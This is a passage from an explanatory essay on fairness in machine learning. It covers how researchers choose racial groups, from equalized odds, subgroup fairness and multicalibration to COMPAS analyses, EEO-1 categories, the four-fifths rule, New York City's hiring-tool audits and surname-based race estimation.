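P(D = 1 | Y = y, A = a) = P(D = 1 | Y = y, A = b), for y = 0 and y = 1 and every pair of groups a and b

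With y = 1, this is the earlier condition of equal true positive rates. With y = 0, it also requires equal false positive rates, meaning that people who would default must have the same chance of approval in every group. The definition covers attributes with values "in any space", so A can have any number of values.

Hardt and colleagues also showed how to repair an existing rule without retraining it. The repaired rule looks only at the original decision and the person's group, and it may flip some decisions at random. Write F and T for the original false and true positive rates in a group, and F′ and T′ for the repaired ones. The best repair solves this problem:

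minimise the expected cost of errors, subject to

(F′ₐ, T′ₐ) ∈ Pₐ for every group a

F′ₐ = F′_b and T′ₐ = T′_b for every pair of groups a and b

Here Pₐ is the region with corners (0, 0), (Fₐ, Tₐ), (1 − Fₐ, 1 − Tₐ) and (1, 1). It contains every pair of rates that flipping decisions in group a can produce. The best repair is the pair of rates with the lowest loss among those achievable in every group. Finding it is a linear program, a standard type of problem that computers solve quickly.

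The invented bank from earlier had false positive rates of 12.5 per cent for white applicants and 10 per cent for Black and Asian applicants. If both kinds of error count equally, the best way to equalise the rates gives all three groups the rates Black applicants already had, a false positive rate of 10 per cent and a true positive rate of 50 per cent. This makes decisions about white and Asian applicants worse, and the bank's mistakes rise from 280 to 480. A method that used the credit score could do better, because a score contains more information than a yes-or-no decision. The calculation would be correct whatever the three groups were called.

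### Unnamed groups and two groups

A researcher who writes A = 0 and A = 1 makes two choices: to leave the groups unnamed and to assume there are only two. People often confuse these choices, but they are separate. A paper can compare two named groups, such as Black and white, or prove a theorem about any number of unnamed groups. Generality is a reason to leave groups unnamed, but not to limit them to two. A method limited to two groups can't use Brazil's five categories without merging some or leaving some out, so it applies less widely than readers might assume from its notation.

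Hardt and colleagues focus on two groups because they think that case contains the main difficulties, and they note that their proof extends directly to more. Each extra group adds two variables and one region to the linear program. *Equalized odds postprocessing under imperfect group information* (2019), which builds on their method, treats only a binary attribute, citing their work as precedent.

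Other methods don't extend so easily. *A comparative study of fairness-enhancing interventions in machine learning* (Friedler, Scheidegger and colleagues, 2018) describes both kinds. A method by Feldman and co-authors changes each feature until its distribution is the same in every group, and it works for any number of groups. Calders and Verwer's method trains one model per group and adjusts the probabilities to shrink the gap between the two groups, so it needs a binary attribute. So does a method by Kamishima and co-authors, which adds a fairness penalty to a standard model. Friedler's team made the two-group version of the data described earlier to accommodate methods like these.

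They also ran Feldman's method on both versions of the data, although it didn't need the binary version. When combined with a support vector machine, a common type of classifier, the method was consistently more accurate with two groups than with the full list. They suspect that larger groups let the method preserve more information. A researcher who wants high accuracy therefore has a reason to merge groups even when the method can handle more.

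Sometimes the software, not the mathematics, limits a method to binary attributes. Reweighing gives each training record the weight P(A = a) × P(Y = y) / P(A = a, Y = y), which doesn't restrict the protected attribute A to two values. Yet *Can Ensembling Pre-processing Algorithms Lead to Better Machine Learning Fairness?* (2022) lists it among the algorithms that accept only binary attributes. The researchers chose sex as their protected attribute partly because it was the only binary one in their three datasets, so they didn't use the race columns in Adult and COMPAS. According to Simson and colleagues, the third dataset, German Credit, doesn't contain enough information to determine a person's sex.

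Even a formula that extends to k groups can become harder to apply as k grows. Exact equality takes only k − 1 equations, because if the Black and Asian rates both equal the white rate, they also equal each other. But real rates are almost never exactly equal, and there are k(k − 1)/2 gaps between pairs of groups to examine. That is 21 for the seven American categories, 171 for the 19 boxes in England and Wales, and 8,001 for the 127 possible American answers.

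To summarize such gaps in one number, Friedler and colleagues used two versions of the disparate impact ratio, which divides another group's selection rate by the privileged group's rate, so that 1 means perfect fairness. The first version merges all the other groups before computing the ratio, and the second computes a ratio for each group and averages them. The invented bank scores 1 on both. The merged ratio is 50/50, and the average of 30/50 for Black applicants and 70/50 for Asian applicants is also 1.

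Reporting the largest gap avoids this problem, but it doesn't show which groups fare worst. In *Towards Intersectionality in Machine Learning*, Wang, Ramaswamy and Russakovsky (2022) trained several fairness algorithms on Californian data from Folktables and ranked the groups by true positive rate. The ranking closely followed the groups' order in the original data, so groups that started with fewer good outcomes still tended to have lower true positive rates after the fairness training.

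### Subgroup fairness

In 2017 two teams independently proposed fairness guarantees that cover a very large number of overlapping groups at once. These guarantees are the best technical answer to the two-group limit. They also suit the American standard, under which one person can be both Black and Asian.

*Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2017) begins with a classifier that accepts only Black men and white women. If the four combinations of race and sex are equally common, it accepts half of each racial group and half of each sex. It therefore passes separate fairness tests on race and sex, even though it rejects every Black woman.

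Their remedy is to choose a large collection of groups that simple rules can pick out from the protected attributes, and to require for every group g in it that

P(g) × |P(D = 1 | g) − P(D = 1)| ≤ γ

The first factor is the group's share of the population, the second is the distance between its selection rate and the overall rate, and γ is a small tolerance. For Black women in the example, the left side is 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125, so the classifier fails for any γ below 0.125. A similar condition covers false positive rates. The collection can't include every conceivable group, because any imperfect classifier is unfair to the group of people it gets wrong.

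Checking many groups takes surprisingly little data. With d yes/no attributes there are at least 2ᵈ groups, but the number of records needed to check them to within ε grows only roughly in proportion to d/ε². Twenty attributes give over a million groups, and checking them takes about twice as much data as checking the groups formed by ten.

Computation is harder, because finding the worst-treated group is equivalent to finding a rule that predicts the algorithm's decisions from people's protected attributes, and no efficient method can do this in every case. But ordinary learning methods often work in practice. Kearns and colleagues used them to equalise false positive rates on a crime dataset with 18 protected attributes, whereas their later study, described above, protected two racial percentages.

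The condition needs little data, but it multiplies each gap by the group's share. Himmelreich, Lum and colleagues (2024), in *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness*, point out that a group whose share is below the tolerance has essentially no protection. The 18 Native American defendants in COMPAS are 0.25 per cent of the file. With a tolerance of γ = 0.01, an algorithm could label every one of them high risk and still satisfy the condition.

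The weighting can also discourage researchers from collecting more data on small groups. A gap of 70 points in a group that makes up 1 per cent of the records scores 0.007. If researchers collect more data on the group until it makes up 20 per cent, the same gap scores 0.14, and an algorithm that passed before now fails.

Kearns and colleagues argue that some allowance for group size is statistically necessary, and they are right that nobody can measure a rate precisely from 18 people. The problem gets worse quickly with more attributes. Himmelreich's team counts 2,592 intersecting groups in a plausible European audit with three yes/no attributes, three genders, nine ethnic backgrounds and twelve nationalities.

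They prefer to set a minimum standard for every group and to state who bears the burden of proof. Suppose the standard is 70 per cent accuracy and a group has 18 members. An "optimist" accepts the algorithm unless the data show that it falls short, so 10 correct predictions are enough. A "pessimist" accepts it only if the data show that it meets the standard, which takes 16. This approach holds small groups to the same standard as large ones and makes the choice between the two rules visible, though the uncertainty remains.

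### Multicalibration

Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, work with predicted probabilities instead of yes/no decisions. A predictor is calibrated if, among the people it gives an 80 per cent chance of repaying, about 80 per cent do repay. Multicalibration requires this in every group S in a chosen collection and for every predicted value v, up to a tolerance α:

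|P(Y = 1 | R = v, S) − v| ≤ α

If a lender's scores only have to be calibrated for Black applicants as a whole, the lender can give all of them the group's average score, which hurts those with good finances. The lender can't do this if the scores must also be calibrated for smaller groups, such as Black applicants with stable jobs.

Multicalibration guarantees accurate predictions, even if they differ between groups. Its developers give the example of Tay-Sachs disease, which is much more common among Ashkenazi Jews than in the general population. A genetic test should predict different risks for the two groups, and forcing their error rates to match could make the test worse. Subgroup fairness can require matching error rates, so it can conflict with multicalibration.

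The original algorithm needs a number of records proportional to

log(number of groups) / (α^5.5 × s^1.5)

where s is the share of the smallest group. Adding groups is cheap, but precision is not. Halving α multiplies the data needed by about 45, and halving s multiplies it by nearly 3.

*The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) proves that multicalibration with a total error of ε requires about 1/ε³ records, and that this many are enough. Halving the error therefore takes eight times as much data, compared with four times for ordinary calibration. The original algorithm needed about 1/ε⁷ records when its error is converted to the same measure. Richer predictions require more data. *Sample Complexity of Multicalibration for Multilevel Properties* (2026) gives 1/ε⁴ for an average together with a measure of spread, and 1/ε⁵ for mean, variance and skewness.

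The 1/ε³ rate applies when the list of groups grows with the required precision. For a fixed list the rate is 1/ε², because the groups divide people into a fixed number of cells and a researcher can predict the average outcome in each. The seven American categories produce 127 such cells. A predictor built this way satisfies the condition for the official list, but it gives the same score to everyone with the same racial answer, which is the lazy lending that Hébert-Johnson's team wanted to rule out.

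Small groups remain a problem here too. *Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration* (2026) notes that the usual error measure can be low for a small group even when the predictions for that group are badly off, and it adds a measure that corrects for group size. *Measuring multi-calibration* (2025) proposes a different measure and tries it on American Community Survey data. This measure divides each group's error by the amount that chance would produce and reports the worst group. It therefore shows where the evidence of a problem is strongest, but a large error in a tiny group may still not stand out.

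### Whether abstraction hides the harm

Hanna and colleagues object that treating race as an attribute leaves out the institutions and history behind racial inequality. The theorems above would be equally true if A recorded whether people were left-handed, but that doesn't make them wrong, just as the formula for an average is correct whatever the numbers measure. The objection is stronger against anyone who thinks that satisfying a fairness condition is enough to make an algorithm racially fair.

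The theorem is correct, but it can be applied to groups that hide harm, as the invented bank shows. Suppose the researcher merges Black and Asian applicants into one non-white group before repairing the decisions. White and non-white applicants already have similar rates, so the best repair approves about 3 per cent of the rejected non-white applicants at random and changes almost nothing else. The bank now satisfies equalized odds exactly, yet a good Black borrower has a 51 per cent chance of approval and a good Asian borrower has a 90 per cent chance.

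Better racial categories wouldn't solve every problem. Hardt and colleagues proved that fairness tests based only on the decision, the protected attribute and the outcome can't separate some situations that people would judge differently. For example, one bank might reject more Black applicants because their incomes are lower, and another because it penalises Black neighbourhoods. If both banks have the same number of applicants for each combination of race, decision and outcome, every test of this kind gives them the same result.

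The recorded outcomes may themselves be unfair. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues acknowledge that multicalibration doesn't address unfair data, and they see a case for preferential treatment where past discrimination has lowered a group's income. Someone who knows only that the protected attribute A has two values can't tell whether there is such a case for either group.

Wang and colleagues also complain that neither of the 2017 papers contains the word "intersectionality", Kimberlé Crenshaw's term for discrimination against Black women that isn't simply the sum of racism and sexism. They admire the technical work but think that omitting the word cuts readers off from a long literature on which combinations matter. This is a fair criticism of the presentation, though the guarantee for Black women is the same with or without the word.

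### Who names the groups

Defenders of abstraction can answer most of this criticism by dividing the labour. Theorists prove what holds for any groups, and the people who apply the method decide which groups matter and what harm they face. A lender in Los Angeles, for example, knows more about its applicants than a mathematician does. This division is reasonable if the people applying the method actually make those decisions.

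Leaving race abstract lets whoever applies a method choose the categories, but the evidence suggests that they often don't, or that they choose for convenience. Researchers apply methods themselves when they test them on real people, and most of those who used COMPAS reduced its six race labels to two. Simson and colleagues also found that 23 of 262 experiments gave too little information to tell which protected attributes the researchers had used. Of 26 widely cited fairness algorithm papers that Wang and colleagues reviewed, 16 proposed methods that could go beyond a binary attribute, but only 7 of those reported results on more than one kind of identity, such as race and sex together.

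There is less evidence from companies, but it points the same way. *MCGrad* (Tax, Haimovich and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta applied multicalibration to hundreds of models it had in use. Many engineers there struggled to define the groups they should protect and had no guidelines for doing so. The paper cites earlier interviews across the industry that found much the same.

Meta's MCGrad removes the need to specify groups. An engineer gives it a list of features, such as age and country, and the software repeatedly looks for combinations of them where the predictions are wrong and corrects those predictions. This works well by its own measure. Tax and colleagues tested it on 11 public datasets, using groups that earlier researchers had defined by attributes that included race in most of the datasets. MCGrad reduced the error for these groups by an average of 54 per cent without being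 given the groups, compared with 51 per cent for a rival method that was given them.

An algorithm may not need a list of racial groups to treat them better, provided its features can identify those groups. But Tax and colleagues could show this only because someone had already named the groups to check. Their results from Meta's products cover accuracy and calibration for all users together. MCGrad beat the existing method in 24 of 27 live tests, but the published figures for those tests are not broken down by race. *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) describes the same problem for multicalibration in general, since in practice the guarantee covers only groups that someone specified in advance or that the search happened to find.

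## The case for comparing two groups

American researchers can defend comparing only Black and white people. The divide between these two groups has its own legal and economic history, and many datasets have too few people from other groups to give reliable results for them. Both arguments are serious, but most papers that compare two groups include neither.

### The Black/white divide

Benthall and Haynes (2018), in *Racial categories in machine learning*, object to treating race as a generic protected class, and take the classification "Black" as their "particular but also paradigmatic case". In their account, Black and white are ranks in a single system that the government helped to build. The 1790 census counted slaves separately from free white people. Several later censuses had a "mulatto" category for people of mixed ancestry. The Supreme Court upheld racial segregation in *Plessy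 v. Ferguson* (1896), and the 1930 census dropped the "mulatto" category and settled on the "one drop rule", under which any African ancestry made a person Black.

Racial rank still affects people's incomes. Benthall and Haynes cite work by Chetty and co-authors, who found that Black children are less likely than white children to rise economically and more likely to fall, even when they grow up on the same block and their parents have similar incomes, education and wealth. The gap comes entirely from differences between Black and white men. An algorithm trained on incomes, addresses or arrests learns from the results of this history. A researcher therefore has a specific reason to expect a gap between Black and white people, and needs only those two groups to test for it.

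A long list of categories can hide that gap, because with seven categories, Black/white is only one of 21 pairs. General language can hide it too. Of the 254 papers on race that Silva and Oduro found, 137 referred only to "racial or ethnic minorities" and 77 named Black or African-diaspora communities, though this count covers only titles and abstracts. In *AI and Blackness* (2021), Dancy and Saucier sorted published AI ethics guidelines by how they discuss bias. More than half made no notable reference to race, and none discussed anti-Blackness, meaning racism specifically against Black people.

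In *The Forgotten Margins of AI Ethics* (2022), Birhane, Ruane and colleagues make a similar complaint about research papers. They read 526 papers published from 2018 to 2021 at FAccT and another AI ethics conference. Forty per cent did not mention any effect of algorithms on people. Another 31 per cent did so only weakly, and most of these did not name the people affected. Based on examples rather than a count, the team also wrote that papers citing ProPublica's COMPAS study often fail to address anti-Blackness in the justice system.

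This is a good argument for naming Black people, but it makes the two-group test harder to defend. Most COMPAS papers already have a group labelled "African-American". Birhane and colleagues wanted them to go beyond a label in a table and discuss why Black communities are more likely to be seen as criminal, and whether improving risk scores does any good.

Benthall and Haynes don't recommend a two-group test either. They warn that using racial categories, even to fight racism, makes the categories seem natural, and their own proposal avoids racial labels. The history they describe also includes people whom a Black/white filter would remove. The Naturalization Act of 1790 limited naturalisation to "free white" people. Congress opened naturalisation to people of African descent in 1870, so by the 1920s the rule mainly excluded Asians. The Supreme Court used it to refuse citizenship to Takao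 Ozawa, born in Japan, in 1922 and to Bhagat Singh Thind, born in India, in 1923. American history is a good reason to make Black/white the main comparison in many studies, but not to delete everyone else from the data.

### The sample-size argument

Suppose an algorithm correctly identifies 80 per cent of the people who have the outcome. If there are 1,000 such people in the sample, the earlier formula gives a 95 per cent margin of error of

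1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2/1,000) = 0.025

so the true positive rate is probably between 77.5 and 82.5 per cent. With 20 people, the margin is

1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2/20) = 0.175

and the rate could be anywhere from 62.5 to 97.5 per cent. If these are two groups in the same test, a gap of less than about 18 points between them could easily be chance. Getting the margin down to 5 points takes about 246 people.

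For true positive rates in COMPAS, the relevant sample size is the number of people who reoffended. The counts below come from a smaller ProPublica file of 6,172 defendants, which has 31 Asian and 11 Native American people instead of the 32 and 18 in the main file. Responsibly's *Demo*, a replication published with a fairness software package, gives percentages that let readers calculate how many people in each group reoffended. The last column assumes a true positive rate of 80 per cent.

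| Label | Defendants | Reoffended | Margin of error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| African-American | 3,175 | 1,661 | 1.9 |
| Caucasian | 2,103 | 822 | 2.7 |
| Hispanic | 509 | 189 | 5.7 |
| Other | 343 | 124 | 7.0 |
| Asian | 31 | 8 | 28 |
| Native American | 11 | 5 | 35 |

The formula doesn't work for the two smallest groups, since 80 plus 28 is more than 100 per cent. ProPublica's file on violent crime has even fewer people. The figures in *Equal Confusion Fairness* imply that three Asian defendants and one Native American defendant committed another violent crime, and that COMPAS had rated all four as risky. Its true positive rate was therefore 100 per cent for both groups, but we can learn almost nothing from rates based on so few people.

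Comparing more groups also produces more false positives. Six groups give 15 pairs, and even if there were no real gaps, tests at the usual 5 per cent level would find 0.75 "significant" gaps on average. The simplest correction makes each margin of error about 50 per cent wider, which makes real gaps harder to detect. A researcher who picks one comparison in advance doesn't need this correction.

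But the table doesn't justify stopping at two groups. *Exploring Equality* (2025) analyses only Black and white defendants in COMPAS because the other racial groups "are too small", which isn't true of the Hispanic group. *Walk a Mile in Their Shoes* (2022) fits the data better, because it moves the two smallest groups into "Other", leaving four groups. One of its models estimates that Black defendants' average risk score, 5.28 out of 10, would be 4.78 if they were white and 4.41 if they were Hispanic, with their other recorded characteristics unchanged. Limiting the data to Black and white defendants leaves out the Hispanic comparison, where the gap is larger.

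### What ProPublica found

ProPublica's 2016 analysis is the best-known example of what a Black/white comparison can reveal. Among defendants whom COMPAS rated medium or high risk, similar shares of Black and white people reoffended (63 and 59 per cent), but COMPAS more often overestimated the risk of Black defendants and underestimated that of white defendants. Of the defendants who did not reoffend, it had rated 805 of 1,795 Black defendants and 349 of 1,488 white defendants as higher risk, which gives the rates of 45 and 23 per cent mentioned earlier. Of those who did reoffend, it had rated 28 per cent of Black and 48 per cent of white defendants as low risk. Northpointe, COMPAS's developer, replied that the score was unbiased because it was equally predictive for both groups, and that the different error rates resulted naturally from the groups' different risk scores. ProPublica answered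 that COMPAS had put 59 per cent of Black defendants in the higher-risk categories when only 51 per cent reoffended, but 35 per cent of white defendants when 39 per cent did. Each side's figures can be right, because an imperfect score can't have both equal predictive value and equal error rates when the groups reoffend at different rates. Philosophers have joined the dispute over which kind of equality matters, and *Fairness in machine learning* (2020) argues against using equal false positive rates as the measure of fairness.

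The gap in false positive rates also remained after a correction to the data. According to *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019), ProPublica had included reoffenders from after its two-year cut-off date, which inflated the reoffending rates. In the corrected file, 43 per cent of Black defendants reoffended, not 51 per cent. The correction did not change the false positive rates, because they depend only on people who did not reoffend.

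ProPublica could have found this gap without removing anyone from its data, since a table of six groups would show the same rates for Black and white people. Focusing on two groups made the result easy to understand, which probably helps explain its influence.

### Three pairs, three questions

Black/white, Black/non-Black and white/non-white are different comparisons. ProPublica's published counts are enough to calculate the false positive rates for all three.

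| Comparison | First group | Second group | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black/white | 44.8% | 23.5% | 21.4 |
| Black/non-Black | 44.8% | 22.0% | 22.8 |
| White/non-white | 23.5% | 37.7% | 14.2 |

A Black/white comparison tests whether Black people fare worse than white people, whom American law historically favoured. It is defensible when the study is about the relationship between these two groups, as in a study of a lending algorithm trained on records from a city where banks long refused Black borrowers. The study's conclusions apply to Black and white people, not to "race" or "minorities" in general.

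A Black/non-Black comparison shows whether Black people fare differently from everyone else. It suits a problem specific to Black people, such as a toxicity filter that wrongly flags African American English. Its weakness is that the makeup of "everyone else" varies from place to place. In Broward County, it includes 1,064 people who are neither Black nor white, and their false positive rate of only 19 per cent pulls the non-Black rate below the white rate. According to the documentation for a COMPAS dataset distributed through the R Project for Statistical Computing, an earlier paper had reduced race to "African-American" and "not African-American". The package restores the full list of categories, so users can see who is in the comparison group.

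A white/non-white comparison tests whether white people have an advantage over everyone else. It makes sense when a rule divided people into white and non-white, as in property deeds that barred sales to anyone who wasn't white. It can also be a first check on a system that singles out several minorities. Facebook once let advertisers target people by "ethnic affinity", with options for African American, Hispanic and Asian American users, and ProPublica found that housing advertisers could use these options to exclude those groups.

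White/non-white is a poor default for COMPAS. Non-white defendants who were not Black had a lower false positive rate than white defendants, so grouping them with Black defendants shrinks the gap between white and non-white defendants. Yet AIF360, the IBM software package that codes the Adult dataset as white/non-white, also codes COMPAS defendants as "Caucasian" or "Not Caucasian" unless the user changes the setting.

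### The people left out

Simson and colleagues think that reducing the data to two groups harms the people left out, both immediately, because the analysis neglects them, and in the long run, because it makes excluding them seem legitimate.

The immediate harm depends on how a study is used. A paper that tests a new method on old Florida records doesn't change anyone's sentence. But if a court adopted a tool corrected only for Black and white defendants, nothing in the correction would limit its errors for anyone else. Such errors can be large. In the violent crime file, the figures in *Equal Confusion Fairness* imply that COMPAS flagged only 10 of the 35 Hispanic defendants who reoffended, or 29 per cent, compared with 53 per cent of all reoffenders. These errors favoured Hispanic defendants, but a researcher who had filtered them out couldn't have known that.

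It is harder to test whether researchers compare two groups only because it is the norm. Reducing COMPAS to two groups is common, but researchers may still have thought the choice through. Better evidence comes from cases where the stated reason doesn't fit the data, as when 509 Hispanic defendants are described as "too small" a group, or where two groups is the software's default. Researchers who have an argument for using two groups can avoid this criticism by stating that argument and reporting how many people the filter removes.

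The simplest way to keep small groups in a study is to report their results with the uncertainty. ProPublica's regression kept all six labels and estimated how race relates to the odds of a medium or high score, after adjusting for age, sex, criminal history and later reoffending. Relative to white defendants, the odds were 1.6 times as high for Black defendants, with a 95 per cent interval from 1.4 to 1.8. For the 11 Native American defendants, they were 4 times as high, but the interval runs from 0.9 to 18. This result, which a Black/white filter would have removed, is a good reason to collect more data, though it doesn't prove bias against Native Americans.

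Researchers can also reduce the risk of false alarms while comparing more than two groups. In *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing* (2023), Cherian and Candès calculate error bounds that hold for many groups at once. On COMPAS, their method traced the high false positive rate among Black defendants to younger ones. It also flagged women under 25 because an unusually low share of those rated high risk reoffended. *Auditing Predictive Models for Intersectional Biases* (2023) starts with two groups, a protected class and everyone else, then searches within the protected class for the subgroups with the largest unexplained differences.

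Pooling several years of data helps with medium-sized groups. ProPublica had two years of scores, and at the same rate, under three years of Broward County data would include the 246 Hispanic reoffenders needed for a 5-point margin. For Asian defendants it would take about 60 years, so researchers would have to pool data from many counties and assume that COMPAS works similarly in all of them and that their officials assign racial labels the same way.

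Another option is to borrow strength, which means combining a small group's own result with information from other groups. A simple version is

estimate = w × (the group's rate) + (1 − w) × (the overall rate), with w = n/(n + k)

Here n is the number of people in the group, and k is larger when groups tend to be alike. COMPAS gave a medium or high score to 8 of the 11 Native American defendants, or 73 per cent, compared with 45 per cent of all defendants. If k is 20, w is 0.35 and the estimate for Native Americans is 55 per cent. For the 3,175 Black defendants, w is above 0.99, so the estimate is almost the same as their observed rate.

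Such estimates are usually closer to the truth on average than the raw rates of small groups. But they pull an unusual group towards everyone else, so if COMPAS did treat Native Americans much worse, the estimate would understate the difference. Himmelreich and colleagues acknowledge that more elaborate models of this kind, by Foulds and co-authors, may be more accurate than raw rates, but they prefer confidence intervals for judging whether an algorithm is fair. A researcher can publish the raw count, its interval and the adjusted estimate together by adding one row per group.

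## The case for using official categories

A researcher who reports a separate result for every group still has to decide which groups to list. The categories a government already uses are the obvious candidates, and there are three main arguments for them. Other people can compare the results with their own and with population figures. The government has published and tested the definitions. Regulators and courts already work with these categories, so a study that uses them is easier to apply to a legal question.

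### Comparing results with other figures

If 4 per cent of the people a hiring tool recommends are Black, whether that is low depends on how many qualified Black people live in the area, and those figures usually come from official statistics. In *Hazelwood School District v. United States* (1977), the government compared a suburban St. Louis school district, where fewer than 2 per cent of teachers were Black, with the surrounding area, where the 1970 census put the figure at 15.4 per cent. The district wanted to leave out the city of St. Louis, which lowered the area's figure to 5.7 per cent. The Supreme Court sent the case back for a decision on which area to use. Either comparison was possible only because the census and the district had counted the same group.

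The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces laws against workplace discrimination, also makes such comparisons. Commissioner Kalpana Kotagal described the process at the EEOC's *Meeting of July 21, 2026* (2026). When a worker complains, staff compare the employer's report on the race and sex of its employees with the local workforce. A statistically significant gap may lead to a wider investigation. In one recent case, the EEOC was investigating whether Vallarta Food had discriminated against non-Hispanic workers. The agency defended its subpoena by pointing out that nearly all the employees in the company's report were Hispanic.

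Official categories also help readers compare studies. The FAccT papers that named their groups used 14 different schemas, and a reader can't compare an error rate for "non-Black" people in one paper with a rate for "non-white" people in another.

Even when two datasets use the same racial categories, comparing them may not be fair if they assign people to those categories differently. Until 2005 the EEOC told employers to identify race by looking at their employees, while the census asked people to describe themselves. Anyone who compared the two was partly comparing managers' guesses with people's own answers.

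### Public definitions

Anyone can look up how the federal standard classifies a Samoan or Guatemalan family, but readers often can't find out who is in a paper's "Other" group. The government also tested its 2024 question on a far larger sample than a university research team could afford.

This is a good argument for clarity, but the tests measured how people answer a form, not whether the categories work well for detecting unfair algorithms.

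### How employment law uses the categories

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bans employment discrimination by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. It covers both intentional discrimination and disparate impact, which occurs when a practice that looks neutral excludes one group more than another without being necessary for the job. A program that screens job applications can have a disparate impact even if nobody intended it. Burrows (2026), a former chair of the EEOC, argues in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* that the test for AI is the same as for any other screening device: whether it measures what the job requires.

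A disparate-impact case has three steps. The plaintiff must first show that a particular practice harms one group substantially more than another. The employer must then show that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. If the employer succeeds, the plaintiff can still win by identifying an alternative that would serve the employer's needs with less disparate impact and that the employer refused to adopt.

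Racial categories matter most at the first step, because someone has to calculate a rate for each group. Title VII itself contains no list of races. The usual list comes from the EEO-1, a form that private employers with at least 100 employees, and some smaller federal contractors, must file every year. The form asks for the number of men and women in each of 10 job categories, divided into seven racial and ethnic categories:

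- Hispanic or Latino
- White
- Black or African American
- Native Hawaiian or Other Pacific Islander
- Asian
- American Indian or Alaska Native
- Two or More Races

The EEO-1 list puts all Hispanic employees in its first category, whatever their race, so each person has exactly one value of the protected attribute A. The 2024 federal standard also has seven categories, but one of them is Middle Eastern or North African, which the EEO-1 list lacks because it follows the 1997 standard.

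The EEOC and three other federal agencies adopted the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures in 1978. The Guidelines contain the four-fifths rule, which compares each group's selection rate with that of the most successful group:

impact ratio of group g = selection rate of g / highest selection rate of any group

Agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of disparate impact. The table below applies the rule to invented figures for a hiring tool that screened 2,000 applicants.

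| Category | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hispanic or Latino | 300 | 96 | 32% | 0.64 |
| White | 1,000 | 420 | 42% | 0.84 |
| Black or African American | 300 | 84 | 28% | 0.56 |
| Native Hawaiian or Other Pacific Islander | 10 | 4 | 40% | 0.80 |
| Asian | 340 | 170 | 50% | 1.00 |
| American Indian or Alaska Native | 10 | 3 | 30% | 0.60 |
| Two or More Races | 40 | 16 | 40% | 0.80 |

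Asian applicants have the highest rate, so they are the comparison group, not white applicants. The ratios for Black, Hispanic and American Indian applicants are below 0.8. The result for American Indians means little, because selecting one more person would raise their ratio from 0.60 to 0.80. The Guidelines give less weight to differences based on small numbers. They also generally call for these calculations only for groups that make up at least 2 per cent of the local labour force or the employer's workforce.

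The four-fifths rule is a rule of thumb for deciding which cases deserve attention. An employer with a low ratio can still defend its practice at the second step, and courts often prefer tests of statistical significance.

### New York City's audits of hiring tools

New York City uses the EEO-1 categories to regulate algorithms directly. Under Local Law 144 of 2021, an employer may use an automated tool that substantially assists or replaces human decisions about hiring or promotion only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool in advance.

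The auditor calculates a selection rate and an impact ratio for each sex, each of the seven racial categories and each of the 14 combinations of race and sex. If the tool gives scores instead of selecting people, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median. An auditor may leave out the impact ratio for a category with less than 2 per cent of the people in the data, but must still report how many people were in it and their selection rate. In the table above, this exception would cover Pacific Islanders and American Indians.

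A white/non-white test of the same tool would give only two rates. The tool selected 373 of the 1,000 non-white applicants, or 37.3 per cent, compared with 42 per cent of white applicants. The ratio is 0.89, which is comfortably above 0.8. To complete the city's audit, someone would have to recover six selection rates from one average:

37.3% = the sum, over the six non-white groups, of (group's share of non-white applicants × group's selection rate)

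This equation has many solutions. If all six groups had a rate of 37.3 per cent, the lowest impact ratio in the audit would be 0.89, but with the rates in the table it is 0.56. Researchers who have the seven categories can merge them into white and non-white later, but nobody can reverse the merger without the original records.

The city has enforced the law since July 2023, though not very effectively. In December 2025, New York's state comptroller reported that city officials had checked 32 companies and found one violation, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 possible violations at the same companies. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.56 and keep using the tool, although it may face a lawsuit under other laws.

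### Whether the four-fifths rule will survive

The federal rules are in more doubt than the city's. In April 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact rules. On 9 June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026), which advises the executive branch on law, concluded that the EEOC's interpretation of disparate impact, including the Uniform Guidelines, is unconstitutional. According to the Justice Department, the main reason was that the Guidelines pressured employers to discriminate by race to avoid unequal results. The federal personnel office, OPM, has since removed references to the Guidelines from its hiring regulations.

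The EEOC plans to withdraw its part of the Guidelines. Its agenda projected a final decision in November 2026 and an effective date in January 2027, according to the National Law Review, but no final rule has been reported. Other agencies could continue to apply the Guidelines, and the government has approved the related record-keeping until 2029, as DirectEmployers (2026) reports.

Title VII also still covers disparate impact, because Congress wrote it into the statute in 1991. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026), points out that the June opinion doesn't have the force of law and employers can still be liable. Workers can bring such cases themselves even if the federal government doesn't. The argument that courts use official categories has therefore weakened less than the argument that federal regulators use them.

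### Estimating race from surnames and addresses

Many companies don't know the race of the people their algorithms affect. American lenders, for example, usually may not ask about race except in mortgage applications. To test an algorithm anyway, a company can use Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), a method from health research that estimates the probability that a person belongs to each of six racial groups. The formula is

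P(r | s, g) = P(r | s) × P(g | r) / Σ [P(r′ | s) × P(g | r′)]

Here r is a racial group, s is a surname and g is an area, such as a ZIP code. P(r | s) is the share of people with that surname who belong to group r, and P(g | r) is the share of group r's national population that lives in the area. The denominator sums over all six groups so that the probabilities add up to 1.

The formula assumes that, within a racial group, people's surnames are unrelated to where they live. This lets a company use one national table of surnames and one table of areas, instead of needing a table of race by surname for every ZIP code.

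In the invented case below, 60 per cent of people with the surname are white and 30 per cent are Black. The area has a large Black population.

| Group | Share of people with the surname | Residents of the area per 100,000 of the group nationally | Product | Estimated probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 0.60 | 2 | 1.20 | 15.7% |
| Black | 0.30 | 20 | 6.00 | 78.4% |
| Hispanic | 0.04 | 5 | 0.20 | 2.6% |
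| Asian or Pacific Islander | 0.01 | 3 | 0.03 | 0.4% |
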